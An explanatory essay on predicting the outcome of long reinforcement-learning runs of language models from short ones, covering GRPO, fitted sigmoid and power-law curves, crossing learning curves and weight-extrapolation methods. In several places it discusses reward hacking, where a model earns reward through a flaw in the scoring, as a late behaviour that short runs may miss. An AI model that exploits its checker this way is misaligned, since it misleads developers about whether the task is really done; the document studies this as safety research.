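# Forecasting long reinforcement learning runs of language models from short, cheap ones

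## Short and long training runs, and what a forecast must predict

Most current language models go through reinforcement learning late in their training. A model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus (pretraining). Its developers then set it tasks, score its attempts, and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring attempts more likely. When a program does the scoring, by comparing an answer with a known result or running unit tests on code, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The tasks are usually in mathematics and programming because, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) note in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, correctness in these subjects does not depend on subjective judgement.

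Large laboratories continue this stage for thousands of steps, while most academic experiments stop after a few hundred. Much of what people want to know happens late in training. Performance levels off, and the model's outputs may become less varied or grow until they hit the length limit. The model may also begin reward hacking, earning reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task. The forecasting problem is to infer from a short, cheap run whether and when these changes will occur in a long one.

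### One step of training

Many of the runs in this literature use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close variant. A step begins with sampling: the training software draws a batch of prompts and has the current model write a group of responses to each, often 16. A response is one complete answer including its reasoning, and many papers call it a rollout. A checker then gives each response a reward, say 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. From the rewards in a group of G responses the algorithm computes an advantage for each:

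A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Suppose 4 of 16 responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only 1 of the 16 is correct, its advantage rises to +3.87. Training therefore reinforces rare successes more strongly, which helps if they are real but does harm if they exploit a flaw in the reward.

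The step ends when the algorithm updates the weights to make the tokens (words or word pieces) of responses with a positive advantage more probable and those of responses with a negative advantage less probable. Once a token's probability has moved more than a set proportion, typically 20 per cent, from its value at sampling time, the algorithm removes the incentive to move it further. This limits how much one batch can change the model. Older methods needed a second network, the value model, to estimate how good a response was relative to expectation. GRPO avoids this extra computation by using the group's mean reward instead.

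If all 16 responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches nothing. Learning depends on the model still producing different answers to the same question, and the usual measure of that is entropy. At any point in a response the model assigns a probability p(v) to each token v that could come next, and the entropy of that distribution is

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

If only two tokens are possible at a position, the entropy is 0.69 when their probabilities are 50/50, 0.33 at 90/10, and 0.06 at 99/1. Training logs usually give the average over many positions. Low entropy matters, for example, when one such choice decides whether the answer is right. At 90/10, a group of 16 responses contains the less likely token at least once about 81 per cent of the time. At 99/1 the figure is 15 per cent, so most groups carry no information about the alternative. Entropy collapse is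 a fall in entropy so large that the model almost stops sampling alternatives.

### How long real runs are

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) used a fairly ordinary setup of four rented GPUs. Its runs lasted up to 312 steps, a length set by the budget of $120 to $140 per full run. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 12 and 14 billion parameters for 200 steps and later extended two of the runs to step 350. ProRL, a 2025 project on deliberately prolonged training, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for roughly 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour), according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025). Khatri, Madaan and colleagues themselves trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps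 and 100,000 GPU-hours, using a recipe named ScaleRL, to test whether a curve fitted to the earlier part of a run predicts the rest. A recipe here means everything that defines a run: the starting model, the prompts and their order, the algorithm and the settings.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model that made RLVR famous in early 2025, took a similar number of GPU-hours. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 10,400 steps on 512 H800 GPUs over about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because ScaleRL ran on GB200s, a newer and considerably faster chip. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented model family, the developers first trained for about five days, then picked the best run and continued it for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. The continuation alone took about 113,000 GPU-hours. Not every released model had a long run. The one in *A Sovereign, Indic-First,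 Reasoning Model* (2026) had 40 steps of reinforcement learning, which took 763 GPU-hours.

Most people measure a run's length in steps, but steps are a poor unit because the number of responses per step varies between runs. Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 512 prompts at every step, so their 200 steps produced 1.6 million responses. ScaleRL's run had 7,400 steps of 2,048 responses each, or 15.2 million responses in total. It was 37 times as long as Cheng and colleagues' run in steps, but about 9 times as long in responses. The table adds DeepSeek-R1-Zero and *SCALECUA* (2026), a project that trains agents to operate a computer through its screen.

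| Run | Steps | Responses per step | Total responses | Steps relative to Cheng | Responses relative to Cheng |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SCALECUA* (maximum) | 1,000 | 256 | 0.26 million | 5 | 0.16 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 200 | 8,192 | 1.6 million | 1 | 1 |
| *DeepSeek-R1* (R1-Zero) | 10,400 | 512 | 5.3 million | 52 | 3.3 |
| Khatri and colleagues (ScaleRL) | 7,400 | 2,048 | 15.2 million | 37 | 9.3 |

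The ScaleRL row treats 2,048 as the number of responses in a batch, which is almost certainly correct. Khatri and colleagues describe this batch as 2.5 times the size of their standard batch of 768, which consists of 48 prompts with 16 responses each. In one place they write "2048 prompts", which would make the total 16 times larger. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) also counts responses, with 128 prompts and 16 responses each making a batch of 2,048. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) is ambiguous, because a batch size of 8,192 "with each sample generating 16 rollouts" could mean 8,192 or 131,072 responses per step.

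The word "step" also means different things in different papers. In DeepSeek's run, a step is one update of the weights on 512 responses. The model sampled 8,192 responses at a time, enough for sixteen updates, so the 10,400 steps took only 650 rounds of sampling. Cheng and colleagues call a whole round of 8,192 responses one step and split it into minibatches of 128, which makes four updates per step if the 128 counts prompts. On that assumption, DeepSeek's run was about 13 times as long as theirs in weight updates. It was 52 times as long in steps and a little over 3 times as long in responses.

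Responses also differ in length. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) gives mean response lengths of 4,472 tokens in one measurement and 9,579 in another for JustRL, a mathematics recipe with 2,048 responses per step. The hardware generated tokens at nearly the same speed in both, so sampling for a step would take more than twice as long with the longer responses. Steps can be much larger in agent training, where a response can include a long series of tool calls. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports steps of 1,568 prompts with 16 responses each, which comes to about 25,000 responses and 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens per step. Cheng and colleagues capped responses at 16,384 tokens, so their 200-step run generated at most 27 billion tokens, as many as seven to ten of Xiaomi's steps. Even ScaleRL's 7,400 steps, at that recipe's default response limit, would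 generate fewer tokens than a hundred of Xiaomi's.

Which unit to use depends on the event being forecast. If a late failure comes from the weights drifting away from their starting values, the number and size of the updates should matter most, but if it depends on a chance discovery, the number of responses should. Suppose the starting model finds a particular loophole once in five million responses on average, and nothing in training changes that rate before the first discovery. The model would then have a 28 per cent chance of finding the loophole in a run the size of Cheng and colleagues', and a 95 per cent chance in one the size of ScaleRL. Comparing these two runs by steps would overstate the difference between them, and comparing ScaleRL with DeepSeek-R1-Zero by steps would put them in the wrong order.

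### Directions and targets

The simplest forecast is for a later point in the same run, where only the amount of training differs. The extrapolation factor measures how far ahead the forecast reaches. It is the compute at which someone tests the prediction, divided by the largest compute used to make it. This factor was 2 for ScaleRL's longest run, from 50,000 GPU-hours to 100,000, and just under 2 for Cheng and colleagues. The ratio of compute between a laboratory's run and a university's is usually much larger.

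The training recipe can also change within a single run. DeepSeek's engineers raised the limit on response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and both performance and response length jumped at that point. A forecaster who had only the first 8,000 steps, four fifths of the run, could not have predicted the jump without knowing the schedule. *Nemotron 3 Ultra*'s developers also raised their limit during training, from 48,000 tokens to 64,000. Forecasting the rest of a run from its early steps therefore assumes that the recipe stays fixed, but developers often change it during large runs.

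Another kind of forecast goes from small models to larger ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits learning curves to small models of several sizes, estimates the curves for sizes that nobody trained, and derives how to divide a total compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20 per cent at 50 million parameters to 28 per cent at 680 million, though all these models are far smaller than any frontier model. Khatri and colleagues also predicted the later performance of a much larger model, Llama-4 Scout, and did so well, but they used the early part of Scout's own run. Their result shows that the method works on two models, but not that the 8-billion-parameter run would have predicted Scout's performance. Scout matched the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement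 learning compute.

Extrapolating to another recipe is the least reliable step, because recipes don't vary along a single quantity that a trend could follow. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on identical mathematics problems, and the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the 48,000 mathematics problems reversed the change in how many problems Qwen could solve on one programming benchmark when given many attempts. An academic group that wants to draw conclusions about a frontier model generally has to extrapolate to a longer run, a bigger model and a recipe it hasn't seen, all at once.

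The difficulty of a forecast also depends on what it predicts. A level, such as the final pass rate on held-out problems or the ceiling that performance approaches, is the easiest to forecast. It tends to change smoothly, it cannot exceed 100 per cent, and every evaluation during the run gives some evidence about it.

An onset is the first step at which a behaviour passes a stated threshold, for instance when half of all responses exploit a flaw in the scoring. A short run may end with too few examples of the behaviour to fit a trend. Suppose an exploit starts in 0.01 per cent of responses and its share doubles every 100 steps. It reaches half of all responses at around step 1,230. If the share doubles every 130 steps instead, the onset is at around step 1,600. At step 300, a batch of 8,192 responses would contain about seven exploits in the faster case and four in the slower, too small a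 difference to tell the cases apart from one batch. Developers already act on rough guesses of this kind. In a later stage of R1's training, DeepSeek used rewards from a model of human preferences only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, having found that longer exposure may lead to reward hacking.

The remaining target is a ranking of two recipes by their performance after a long run. A ranking is enough for most papers that propose a new algorithm. It may be easier to predict than a level because errors that affect both recipes equally cancel out, but learning curves can cross. Khatri and colleagues found that small batches can look better early and then fall behind, and that raising the length limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed progress at first but led to a higher final level. In slides for a 2026 conference talk, they concluded, "Cannot fix a low-ceiling recipe by training for longer!"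 A comparison that stops at step 200 may therefore favor the worse recipe, no matter how many times someone repeats it.

For researchers without frontier compute, the value of their experiments depends on how well short runs predict long ones. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of its two models, enough for about 20,000 of the search-agent runs described above. Khatri and colleagues write that dependence on large-scale experiments in the search for better algorithms "sidelines most of the academic community". The problem is harder for safety research, because many of its interesting results are that a behavior did not appear. If a group trains a model for 300 steps in an environment with a known loophole and sees no reward hacking, the result is informative about step 5,000 only if the onset of reward hacking can be forecast. If it can't, the only way to find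 out is to use long runs, which few outsiders have access to.

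## Predicting final performance from the early part of a run

Most forecasting work tries to predict the performance a run will reach if it continues. In the largest test, the 100,000 GPU-hour ScaleRL run, scores from the second half closely followed the curve that Khatri and colleagues had fitted to the first half. It is less clear how much this helps someone with a 300-step run, and the answer depends on where those steps lie on the curve.

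### The ScaleRL curve

The curve relates the pass rate R to the compute C spent on reinforcement learning, measured in GPU-hours:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the pass rate before reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows. Cmid is the compute at which the run has made half of the gain from R0 to A. B sets how sharply the curve rises around that midpoint. Reaching 90 per cent of the gain takes 81 times as much compute as reaching 10 per cent when B = 1, and 9 times as much when B = 2. The curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic compute axis.

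To measure R, Khatri and colleagues held out 1,000 of the roughly 53,000 mathematics problems in their dataset. Every 100 steps, the model answered each held-out problem 16 times, and the average pass rate became one point on the curve. Fitting all three parameters at once was difficult, so they used a grid search. They tried ceilings from 0.45 to 0.80 in steps of 0.005, each with 100 midpoints between 100 and 40,000 GPU-hours. They found the best B for each pair and kept the combination with the smallest squared error.

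Two reinforcement learning runs of the same recipe usually differ slightly in final performance. Khatri and colleagues trained ScaleRL three times and found that the fitted A varied by at most 0.015 either way, so they treat differences in A of less than 0.02 as noise. Three runs are few for estimating an error margin, and all three used a stable recipe, so less stable recipes may vary more.

Pretraining studies usually fit a power law instead, here R = A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. The power law predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning a model that solves every problem, when fitted to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run. The S-shaped curve predicted 0.645 from the same data, and the run levelled off near 0.65.

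The power law fails here because of its shape. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, it is steepest at the start and then flattens, but this run got steeper for a while. On the fitted S-curve, the slope at 10,909 GPU-hours is about eight times the slope at 1,500. Since a power law cannot bend upwards, its best match to such data is a nearly straight line, which flattens only at a very high ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues left out the first 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's estimate of the ceiling fell to 0.74. The estimate was right only when they fitted the power law to late data alone, for instance from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours. Far beyond the midpoint the two formulas are practically the same, so a power law works once the expensive part of the run is over.

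### How far ahead the tests look

In smaller tests, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours and checked it at 16,000. They did this for the three repeats of ScaleRL and for a set of variants that each undid one design choice. For Llama-4 Scout, they fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and the run continued to 45,000. That extrapolation factor of 2.8 is the largest among these tests, and most of the others have a factor of 2. In every test, the later scores lay close to the extended curve.

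Even a factor of 2 overstates the difficulty of the task, because both runs had already made most of their gain. By the fitted parameters, the standard run had made 90 per cent of its gain at 8,000 GPU-hours and would reach 97 per cent at 16,000. The longest run would go from 93 per cent at 50,000 to 98 per cent at 100,000. If both started from a pass rate of 0.40, a figure chosen for illustration, the rise left to predict was about 0.015 in the standard run and 0.012 in the longest one. A forecast of no further change would then have been within the 0.02 margin both times.

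The tests show that these runs stayed on their curves, whereas runs with less stable recipes leave theirs and get worse. The tests are much weaker evidence that the formula is the right one, because two curves of different shape can match the same early scores equally well and separate later, as Cheng and colleagues found. The next section discusses this problem.

The other limit is that Khatri and colleagues normally discard the first 1,500 GPU-hours of a run before fitting. At their standard batch size, this is about 1,000 steps, or one pass through the training problems. The pass rate climbs quickly and almost linearly during this period, and in the less stable recipes it often flattens too soon or fluctuates. In the longest run, the fit gave A = 0.645 with or without the early data. But a typical academic run ends before step 1,000, so all of its data come from the part that Khatri and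 colleagues advise against using.

The early part of a standard run also contains a lot of data. At about 1.5 GPU-hours per step, the first 8,000 GPU-hours cover more than 5,000 steps. The amount looks smaller when counted in responses. At 768 responses per step, 1,000 steps produce 0.77 million, about half as many as Cheng and colleagues sampled in 200 much larger steps.

### Curves that cross

A short run can mislead more seriously when it is used to compare two recipes. The table gives the parameters that Khatri and colleagues fitted to four of their runs, and the share of the total gain that each fitted curve implies at two points.

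| Run | A | B | Cmid (GPU-hours) | Share of gain at 4,000 | Share of gain at 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (768 responses per step) | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 | 70% | 97% |
| Large batch (2,048 responses per step) | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 | 15% | 66% |
| Longer responses (limit about 32,000 tokens) | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 | 12% | 66% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 | 48% | 90% |

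If the starting pass rate R0 is again assumed to be 0.40, the standard run's pass rate at 4,000 GPU-hours is 0.40 + 0.21 × 0.70 = 0.55, and the large-batch run's is 0.40 + 0.245 × 0.15 = 0.44. An experimenter who stopped there would see the standard recipe ahead by 11 percentage points, far outside the noise, and would choose it. But the curves cross near 30,000 GPU-hours, and the large batch leads by more than 0.02 only after about 53,000. The crossing point moves to about 38,000 GPU-hours if R0 is 0.30, and to about 20,000 if R0 is 0.50. With any of these values, an experimenter comparing the runs at 4,000 GPU-hours would choose the wrong recipe.

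Could a fitted curve rescue the short comparison? For the large batch it probably could not. When C is far below Cmid, the formula reduces to

R ≈ R0 + (A − R0) · (C/Cmid)^B

A higher ceiling then has the same effect as an earlier midpoint, so a fit to the data cannot distinguish the two. For example, a curve with A = 0.80 and Cmid = 14,555 stays within 0.003 of the large-batch curve for the first 4,000 GPU-hours, even though the large-batch curve has a ceiling of 0.645. Estimating a ceiling requires data from past the midpoint, and nobody knows in advance where the midpoint is.

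The same difficulty affects ablations, experiments that change one component of a recipe to see what it contributes. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, much of it on ablations. They started from a baseline similar to GRPO, used about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours per run, and extended the runs that stayed stable. Some changes appeared to raise the ceiling. Using higher numerical precision in the model's final layer raised the fitted A from 0.52 to 0.61. It did this by shrinking a mismatch between the GPUs that sample responses and the GPUs that update the weights, which run different software and so compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Replacing the baseline's loss function with one called CISPO also helped. The baseline's loss, taken from a GRPO variant called DAPO, limits changes in token probabilities much as GRPO does. CISPO keeps learning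 from tokens that pass the limit but caps their weight.

Khatri and colleagues then started from the complete ScaleRL recipe, undid one choice at a time, and trained each variant for 16,000 GPU-hours. Nearly all of the differences in ceiling were within the 0.02 margin. Going back to the DAPO loss left A about the same and mainly made the run less efficient, lowering B from 2.01 to 1.77. Undoing the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although the fix still helped Scout. An improvement that added nine points of pass rate in one recipe therefore added almost nothing in another. Khatri and colleagues kept such components anyway, arguing that they add stability that may matter in other settings.

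Small-scale results about algorithms are hard to generalize because even a perfectly measured performance ceiling applies to only one recipe, and a component's effect on that ceiling depends on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues find that larger batches, longer responses and bigger models raise the ceiling, while the method of averaging the loss or normalizing advantages mostly affects how fast a run reaches it. This pattern may hold for other recipes.

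### Power laws across model sizes

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fitted curves with no ceiling below a perfect score. They trained models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems sorted from easy to hard. They then tracked the error rate L, which is one minus the pass rate, on 500 held-out problems. For a model with N parameters and compute C they fitted

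log L = −k(N) · log C + E(N), with k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N0/N)

The slope k measures how efficiently a model learns. It grows with model size but levels off towards Kmax, and N0 is the model size at which k reaches half of Kmax. With the coefficients from base models of up to 32 billion parameters, doubling the compute cuts the error rate of a 7-billion-parameter model by about 3 per cent and that of a 72-billion-parameter model by about 8 per cent. These are relative cuts, so an error rate of 0.50 in the larger model would fall to about 0.46.

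Tan and colleagues made two kinds of forecast. One used the smaller models to predict the slope of the 72-billion-parameter model, and the prediction agreed closely with the actual run. This goes further than the ScaleRL work, where every forecast used the early part of the same model's run. But the formula covers only the slope and has no rule for how E changes with model size, so predicting the larger model's score still takes at least one measurement from that model. The other kind used the first steps of a run to predict the rest of it. Fits of both kinds had an R² above 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect match.

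The law's formula also fit Llama 3 models, but with different coefficients. Kmax was between 0.07 and 0.09 for the Llama models, versus 0.13 to 0.15 for the comparable Qwen models. Applying the Qwen coefficients to a 70-billion-parameter Llama would overestimate its slope by a third or more. Tan and colleagues conclude that the law is "architecture-agnostic", but this applies to the formula, not to the coefficients a forecaster needs.

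A power law probably works here, despite failing badly on the ScaleRL run, because these runs are short. With 512 problems per batch, one pass through 50,000 problems takes about 100 steps, and a short stretch of an S-curve looks straight. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve, very similar to Khatri and colleagues' formula, to the first 30 per cent of each run, and it also predicts the rest well. Its midpoints lie between about 3,600 and 5,900 problems, which is 7 to 11 steps into training.

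The two projects can be compared by measuring their data against those midpoints. Thirty per cent of Tan and colleagues' data is about 15,000 problems, or 2.6 to 4.2 times the midpoint. Khatri and colleagues' fits used data up to 3.1 times the midpoint for the standard run, 3.8 times for Scout and 4.6 times for the longest run. All of these forecasts therefore began when the run was well past halfway to its ceiling. The midpoint came within about 10 steps in Tan and colleagues' runs but at roughly step 1,700 in the standard ScaleRL run, so 300 steps could be enough to forecast from with one recipe and far too few with another.

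Tan and colleagues also found crossing curves. At equal compute, their 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one early on, because a smaller model completes more steps for the same compute, but the larger model later overtook it.

They also tested repetition by training on smaller sets of problems and repeating them to keep the total the same. Up to 25 repeats did no noticeable harm, but at 100 repeats the model overfitted and did worse on problems it had not seen. Long runs repeat their problems many times. If a batch of 2,048 responses covers 128 problems, ScaleRL's 7,400 steps amount to about 18 passes, or fewer after allowing for the easy problems that the recipe removes along the way. Overfitting from repetition appears late in a run, so it cannot be detected from a single pass.

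### Early plateaus

Some researchers have concluded that most of a run is unnecessary. Nimmaturi, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Scaling Laws for Efficient GRPO Training of Large Reasoning Models*, trained four Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on a single GPU. To fit them into memory they stored the weights at reduced precision and trained only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA. In all four models the reward rose slowly for the first tenth of the run and steeply for the next tenth, and was then almost flat. They suggest stopping after 20 or 30 per cent of the planned training. (Their abstract puts the point of negligible gains at about 80 per cent of one pass through the data, which is quite different advice.)

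The plateau may be real for this setup, but it doesn't apply to ScaleRL. According to its fitted curve, the standard ScaleRL run had made only about 27 per cent of its gain after a full pass through its data, so stopping after a fifth of a pass would have missed nearly all of the gain. A flat reward curve in a small LoRA run may reflect the limits of that run rather than those of reinforcement learning.

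The formulas are also hard to use as forecasts. One includes the maximum reward observed during training, which nobody knows until training ends. Another adds three terms: the initial reward, 2.5 points for every billion parameters, and an S-shaped term worth at most 0.4. For an 8-billion-parameter model at the start of training, it predicts a reward about 20 points above the actual initial reward. In the formula as published, nearly all of the difference between models therefore comes from their size and almost none from training.

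Nimmaturi and colleagues note in passing that reward can stop rising while the weights continue to change substantially. Someone who only wants a higher score can stop at the plateau, but training past it continues to change the model in ways the reward curve doesn't show.

A partly overlapping team later tried to derive the plateau from the training algorithm. Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, describe the gap e between the current expected reward and its final value with the equation for a damped spring:

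m·e″ + c·e′ + k·e = noise

The stiffness k pulls the reward towards its final value, the damping c slows it down, and the inertia m comes from momentum, an optimizer setting that carries part of each update into the next. When damping dominates, the gap to the final value shrinks by a constant percentage per step, which produces a saturating curve. Inertia makes the start slower. The number of responses per prompt should affect the noise but not the average path. The theory also predicts that training becomes unstable when the product of the stiffness, the learning rate and the number of steps between refreshes of the sampling model exceeds one minus the momentum. With momentum at 0.9, a common setting, the limit is 0.1.

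A rule like this could warn of a late failure from quantities measured early, but most of the evidence so far concerns the ordinary curve. The equation fitted training reward with an R² of at least 0.91 on three models, and the average path was about the same for both group sizes tested. Ghosh and colleagues checked the instability rule only in a toy problem where the theory's central assumption, that expected reward summarizes the whole state of the model, holds exactly. Under that assumption, two models with the same reward count as the same, even if one solves the problems and the other exploits the checker. Ghosh and colleagues recommend watching for a gap between training reward and held-out performance, but this detects a failure only after it has begun.

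### Extrapolating the weights

A fitted curve predicts only a score. Researchers who could predict the later model's weights could run any test on it, including tests for unwanted behaviour. Two methods try to predict the weights, and both rely on the finding that reinforcement learning changes a model in a surprisingly simple way.

The earlier method is AlphaRL, from Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*. For each weight matrix they computed the update ΔW, the difference between the trained and the starting weights. They then split it up with a singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple ones in order of size:

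ΔW = σ1·u1·v1ᵀ + σ2·u2·v2ᵀ + …

Each term is a rank-one matrix, so its rows are all multiples of a single row. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of this kind can be described with 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Cai and colleagues kept only the first term, scaled it up to the size of the full update, and added it to the starting model. The result had, on average, about 99 per cent of the fully trained model's accuracy. They report this pattern across 13 models and 10 training algorithms in their 2026 conference paper. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions, did not show the pattern and changed the weights far more.

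To predict a later model, AlphaRL takes the first term from several early checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and fits a linear regression between that term and the checkpoints' accuracy. It then uses the regression in reverse to find the update that should correspond to a chosen target accuracy. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks for Qwen3-8B-Base, trained with GRPO and two related algorithms.

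| Algorithm | 10% of run | 10% + AlphaRL | 40% of run | 40% + AlphaRL | Full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 40.6 | 46.5 | 46.3 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| GRPO | 39.4 | 43.4 | 45.3 | 49.4 | 51.5 |
| RLOO | 39.9 | 43.7 | 46.4 | 48.5 | 50.8 |

Cai and colleagues summarize this as a speedup of up to 2.5 times that keeps over 96 per cent of the performance. That percentage makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the model at 40 per cent of the run already had 87 to 91 per cent of the final score. Starting from that point, AlphaRL recovered practically all of the remaining gain for DAPO, two thirds for GRPO and just under half for RLOO. Starting from 10 per cent of the run, it recovered between a third and a half of the remaining gain.

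Forecasting with AlphaRL also appears to require knowing the final accuracy beforehand, because Cai and colleagues define relative accuracy as a share of the fully trained model's accuracy and set the target to 1. If so, AlphaRL could predict which weights produce a given score, but the score itself would have to come from another source, perhaps a fitted curve.

RELEX, the later method, predicts the weights at a given step. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, also speak of a rank-one structure, but they mean the path of the weights over time. For each weight matrix they list the updates from all early checkpoints and find the single direction v1 that accounts for most of the movement. The position along this direction turns out to grow almost linearly with the number of steps. RELEX fits a straight line, c(t) = a·t + b, to the early positions and extends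 it to a later step T:

W_T = W_0 + c(T)·v1

The calculation takes almost no compute compared with training. Wei and colleagues trained three Qwen models for 500 steps, by which time their scores had levelled off, and gave RELEX only the first 15 to 20 per cent of the steps. On the MATH benchmark, the extrapolated models scored 71.6, 85.6 and 87.4 per cent, and the fully trained ones scored 71.5, 85.5 and 88.5. AlphaRL, given the same early steps, reached 67.3, 80.7 and 85.0. Wei and colleagues think the single direction works well because it filters out noise. Adding more directions made the predictions worse. Fitting a cubic curve instead of a line also made them worse, reducing accuracy at step 500 to 0.1 per cent.

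Beyond step 500 the predictions become unreliable. From the first 50 steps of Qwen3-8B-Base's run, RELEX produced models that scored 84.7 per cent at step 500, 57.4 at step 750 and 22.7 at step 1,000, compared with 73.9 per cent for the untrained model. More data didn't always help. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the score of the model predicted for step 1,000 fell steadily from 78.3 to 50.9 per cent as the observed part of the run grew from 50 steps to 125. The longest window worked well for the other two models. Wei and colleagues say that the right window has to be found by testing each model family.

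RELEX's stable cases are described as extrapolation to 10 or 20 times the observed steps. But the real runs stopped at step 500, so there is no real model at step 1,000 to compare with the predicted one. A predicted model that still scores well is useful, but its score is not evidence that training would have produced that model. An experiment by Cai and colleagues suggests that extrapolation eventually fails because moving further in a good direction stops helping. When they scaled the rank-one update up or down, accuracy rose with its size, levelled off, and was highest at about 70 per cent of the full update's size. Real training can change direction in response to the rewards it gets, while RELEX can only continue along the same line.

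Wei and colleagues discuss a competing method, NExt, whose developers argue that the path need not be straight and train a predictor for curved paths. A curved path must still be learned from early checkpoints, so the method cannot predict a change that those checkpoints show no sign of.

These methods could catch late changes that result from further movement in the same direction. For example, if a model's answers gradually become less varied as the weights move along v1, an extrapolated checkpoint might show it. Testing this would take little compute, but both papers evaluate their extrapolated models mainly by benchmark accuracy, so whether it works is an open question. The methods would miss a change that needs a new direction, such as one that follows the discovery of a loophole or a higher limit on response length. In the earlier example of an exploit that doubles every 100 steps,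 fewer than 2 responses in 10,000 use it at step 75, where RELEX's observation window ended for the two smaller models. Any trace of it in the weights is tiny and probably lies outside the main direction, in the part that RELEX discards as noise.

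## Where fitted performance curves fail

Khatri and colleagues fitted one formula to stable runs and checked it on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems. Other researchers have changed the formula, the measure of performance or the test tasks, and their forecasts failed in several ways.

### Two formulas for the same scores

Cheng and colleagues tested two formulas on two runs of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, one trained on mathematics alone and the other on mathematics plus coding. They fitted both to each run's scores up to step 200. One formula was the S-shaped curve from the ScaleRL work. The other was a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

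R = R0 + B · ln(C/Cref)

R0 is again the starting score, B is now the slope of the line, and Cref is the compute at which the line crosses R0. Every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, so the line has no ceiling. Cheng and colleagues then continued both runs to step 350, just under twice the compute.

Up to step 200, the two curves are often nearly indistinguishable. Both have an R² above 0.99 on average scores and between 0.85 and 0.99 on single benchmarks. After step 200, the mathematics run stayed closer to the line, but the mixed run flattened as the S-curve predicted, and the line increasingly overshot it.

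A forecaster could not have picked the better formula by checking how well each one fit the early scores. In the mathematics run, the S-curve fit the early scores better on four of the five benchmarks, partly because it has three adjustable parameters and the line has only two, but the line made the better forecast. In the mixed run, the line fit the early scores slightly better on ACPBench, a test of planning, but the S-curve predicted the later scores better.

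The coefficients that Cheng and colleagues fitted by step imply the following gains between step 200 and step 350, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Mathematics run, line | Mathematics run, S-curve | Mixed run, line | Mixed run, S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 7.6 | 0.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
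| ACPBench (planning) | 3.4 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 0.8 |

Most of the disagreements are below three points, which noise in a single benchmark could hide. The fitted ceilings disagree much more. On MATH500, the fitted ceiling for the mathematics run hit the highest value allowed, a perfect score. On LiveCodeBench, the mixed run's ceiling was 0.485 with compute measured in GPU-hours and 0.380 with compute measured in steps. The model already scored 0.367 at step 200, so the first ceiling leaves about twelve points to gain and the second about one.

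### Why both formulas fit for a while

Cheng and colleagues also offer an explanation of why such simple formulas work at all. In their theory, a language model first picks a strategy z for a problem x and then uses it to produce an answer y:

p(z, y | x) = p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to use strategies that earned reward on the training problems. The model draws on the same set of strategies for all problems, so the new preferences carry over to other problems with similar features. Cheng and colleagues found some direct evidence for this. They had another language model label the approach in each of 16 responses to 240 questions, using responses from before and after mathematics training. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding question, the original model used three methods, while the trained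 model used binary search all 16 times.

Their theorems about learning curves simplify this further. There is only one training problem, and from some point on the model executes its strategies as well as it ever will. All further progress then comes from u, the probability of choosing a valid strategy. These assumptions imply

du/dt = k · u² · (1 − u)²

where t is training time and k is a constant. Progress is slow while valid strategies are rare, because the model seldom samples them. It is fastest at u = 0.5 and slows again near 1, when few bad choices remain to correct.

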